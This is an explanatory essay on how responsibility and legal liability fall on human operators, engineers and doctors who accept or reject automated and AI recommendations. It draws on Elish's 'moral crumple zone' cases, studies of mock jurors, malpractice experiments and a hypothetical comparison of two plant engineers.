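The guidance assumes that an engineer who signs has enough control to deserve the responsibility. Madeleine Clare Elish, who studies technology and society, argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that this is often untrue. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish uses "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had only limited control over it. This protects the reputation of the technology and of the people who designed and managed it.

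One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and the reactor lost cooling water. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the reactor, so the operators relied on a misleading one, concluded that there was too much water and shut off pumps that would have helped. Newspapers blamed human error and gave less attention to the design of the control room and to the managers, who had known for weeks about trouble with the pipe where the accident began.

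In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors on Air France Flight 447, and the autopilot handed control to the pilots. One pilot raised the nose when the aircraft needed to descend and gain speed. The stall warning stopped at extreme angles and came back whenever a pilot began to lower the nose, which was the correct action. All 228 people on board died. American news reports focused on the pilots' confusion, although Airbus already knew about the icing problem and was replacing the sensors.

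Elish's third case is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The car's software misclassified the pedestrian, and its factory-installed automatic braking was off while Uber's system was driving. Within days, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges.

Later events in that case partly support her. In 2019 a prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. But American accident investigators had found that the driver spent much of the trip looking at a mobile phone. The driver had a real chance to prevent the death, so it is hard to call all of that blame misplaced.

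To show that a person took too much blame, one has to know how much they deserved, and Elish's theory gives no way to measure that. She accepts that the operators and pilots made serious mistakes, and that she is describing public opinion rather than legal liability. Deepwater Horizon fits the theory poorly because BP was convicted of manslaughter and the supervisors nearest to the accident were not.

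Elish also offers a counterexample to her theory. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave six patients massive overdoses, and the public blamed the software. The technicians could not see the fault, and investigators had spent months on the case before most people heard of it. Her theory therefore works best for sudden, well-publicised accidents in which somebody seemed able to intervene, such as a fire the day after an engineer clicked "accept" on an AI recommendation.

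### Experiments on shared mistakes

*Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018) tested how people divide blame between a human and a machine. Participants read about cars with a main driver and a backup driver, either of which could be a person or software. In some stories, the main driver was on course to hit a pedestrian and the backup failed to step in. This resembles an expert review in which an engineer lets a tool's wrong recommendation through.

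When the human and the machine both made a mistake, participants blamed the human more. In the second study, with 382 people, average blame for the machine was about 76 on a 100-point scale if the car was fully autonomous, but only 60 if a human backup had also failed. When only one of them made a mistake, a machine received about as much blame as a human would have. The difference also disappeared in a third study, where every choice would kill somebody. So people tend to excuse a machine when a careless human is also at fault.

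People may blame an engineer or operator who made no mistake. ACSH's *The Illusion of Control* reports an experiment in which people condemned the human more for a self-driving car's crash when the car had a manual mode. They still held the manufacturer more liable than the human, but less so than when the car had none. An "accept" button for AI recommendations could have the same effect in a plant.

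In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 American mock jurors to divide fault for accidents involving generative AI. About 36 percent assigned some of it to the AI. The researchers then told them that an AI cannot legally be at fault and asked them to divide the fault again. In 27 to 73 percent of the cases where someone had blamed the AI, depending on the method of calculation, some of that blame moved to the victim or the AI's user instead of going entirely to the company that deployed it. The scenarios included a fake kidnapping and a weight-loss plan, which are very different from an industrial case such as one involving a compressor.

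The only industrial study among these is a small one from North Carolina State University, described in Safety+Health's *Who (or what) gets blamed when robots are involved*. The researchers gave 164 people stories about failures by teams of workers and robots. Participants usually blamed the human if a worker was operating the robot, but were quicker to blame the robot when it was autonomous. The robots acted rather than advised, so the study did not test how people would judge someone who reviews an AI's recommendations.

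### Doctors who follow or reject AI advice

Medical experiments are closer to the engineer's or operator's position, because a doctor using an AI tool also decides whether to accept its advice. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) asked American adults about a cancer patient harmed by a dose of chemotherapy. The AI had recommended either the standard dose or an unusual one, and the doctor had either followed or rejected the advice. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment and added German adults and German doctors, who stood in for the medical experts on whom German courts rely.

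The table shows how reasonable people found the doctor's decision, from 1 (lowest) to 7, when the AI recommended the standard dose.

| Participants | Doctor followed the advice | Doctor rejected the advice | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| American adults, 2020 | 5.77 | 3.87 | 1.90 |
| American adults, 2023 | 5.45 | 4.74 | 0.71 |
| German adults, 2023 | 5.24 | 4.73 | 0.51 |
| German doctors, 2023–2024 | 6.03 | 5.31 | 0.72 |

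When the AI recommended the unusual dose, it made little difference whether the doctor followed the advice. In a plant, the manufacturer's maintenance interval is roughly equivalent to standard treatment. An engineer who rejects a tool's advice to keep to that interval, and turns out to be wrong, is probably in the worst position.

These results are compatible with those from the car experiments because the medical studies compare one doctor with another, while Awad and colleagues compare a human with a machine. People may judge an engineer who follows wrong advice more leniently than one who rejects right advice, and still blame that engineer more than the software.

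Radiologists face the same pressure. According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), an experiment with more than 1,300 participants suggested that people find a radiologist more culpable for missing an abnormality if an AI had found it. A follow-up study, described in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, tested whether people blame radiologists less if they also read the scan before seeing the AI's result. In the case given to 282 mock jurors, an AI correctly flagged a brain scan, the radiologist saw no bleeding and the patient suffered brain damage. Nearly 75 percent found that the radiologist had failed in their duty if they read the scan only after the AI had flagged it, compared with 53 percent if they had also read it beforehand.

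An engineer who takes and records a handheld reading before opening the tool's explanation is doing something similar, so the step may protect the engineer as well as improve the review. But the radiologist in the study rejected a correct warning, whereas in the frozen sensor case the AI missed the problem. The health-care publication AJMC (2026) points out that nobody knows whether a double reading would help in that situation.

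The effects found in medicine probably run in the same direction in industry, because an ignored warning looks bad in any field, but their size probably differs. American patients often sue doctors by name, whereas an injured contractor usually sues the plant company. Medicine also tends to have clearer standards for treatment than a plant has for a particular bearing. None of these experiments varied how much time the doctor had or whether a manager was pressing for a quick answer.

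### Two engineers who accept the same recommendation

Suppose two engineers at different sites receive the compressor tool's recommendation to postpone maintenance until week 20. At each site, a sensor is frozen, the engineer accepts the recommendation, and hot oil injures a contractor. Ana, the first engineer, has four hours to decide, a handheld meter and the authority to refuse. Ben, the second, has 30 seconds, the tool's own screen and a production target he will miss if he delays the decision.

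In ethics, responsibility depends on what people could have known and done. Ana could have discovered the dead sensor in a few minutes, so much of the blame is hers. Ben had only 30 seconds and a screen showing the same bad data the tool had used, so he could not have discovered it. Most of the blame that would otherwise be his belongs to the managers who set the target and called the result a review.

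Ben is partly to blame. He knew that he had not checked the bearing, and by clicking "accept" he told everyone else that an engineer had. If the software let him mark the recommendation as unchecked, he should have done so, and if not, he could have told his manager. How much one can expect of him also depends on the consequences he would have faced for objecting.

The law follows this reasoning only in part.

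| Question | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Who compensates the contractor? | Her employer, in practice | His employer, in practice |
| Can a German employer recover its own loss? | Part of it, or more if she was grossly negligent | Probably little or nothing |
| Can a professional body discipline the engineer? | Yes, if licensed | Yes, though the pressure may reduce the penalty |
| Can the employer dismiss the engineer fairly? | Quite possibly, for breaking a written rule | Hard to justify in Germany or England |
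| Can a prosecutor bring charges? | Possibly | Possibly, but the managers are also likely targets |

Professional discipline differs most from the ethical answer. Under rules like PEGNL's, engineers remain fully responsible for their work, whatever tools they use. NSPE's board found a cursory review unethical even though the engineer had lost the usual support. Ben's review was cursory because he had no time for a fuller one, but the basic breach is the same. If he had refused to do a cursory review and missed his target, his employer could have dismissed him for missing it in most American states, unless a whistleblower law protected him.

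Criminal law may not excuse Ben either. German courts can find people negligent for taking on a task that they knew, or should have known, they could not do safely. A prosecutor could argue that he should have refused to act as the reviewer. As at Enbridge, formal authority to stop can mean little in practice, so a court that looks only at Ben's job description could overestimate his control.

The plant's records make this more likely, because the software logs Ben's name and the time he clicked "accept" but not the production target. If he had emailed his manager a month earlier to explain that 30 seconds was too short, he would have much better evidence for a tribunal or a prosecutor. The email would also help the contractor's claim against the company by proving that the managers knew.
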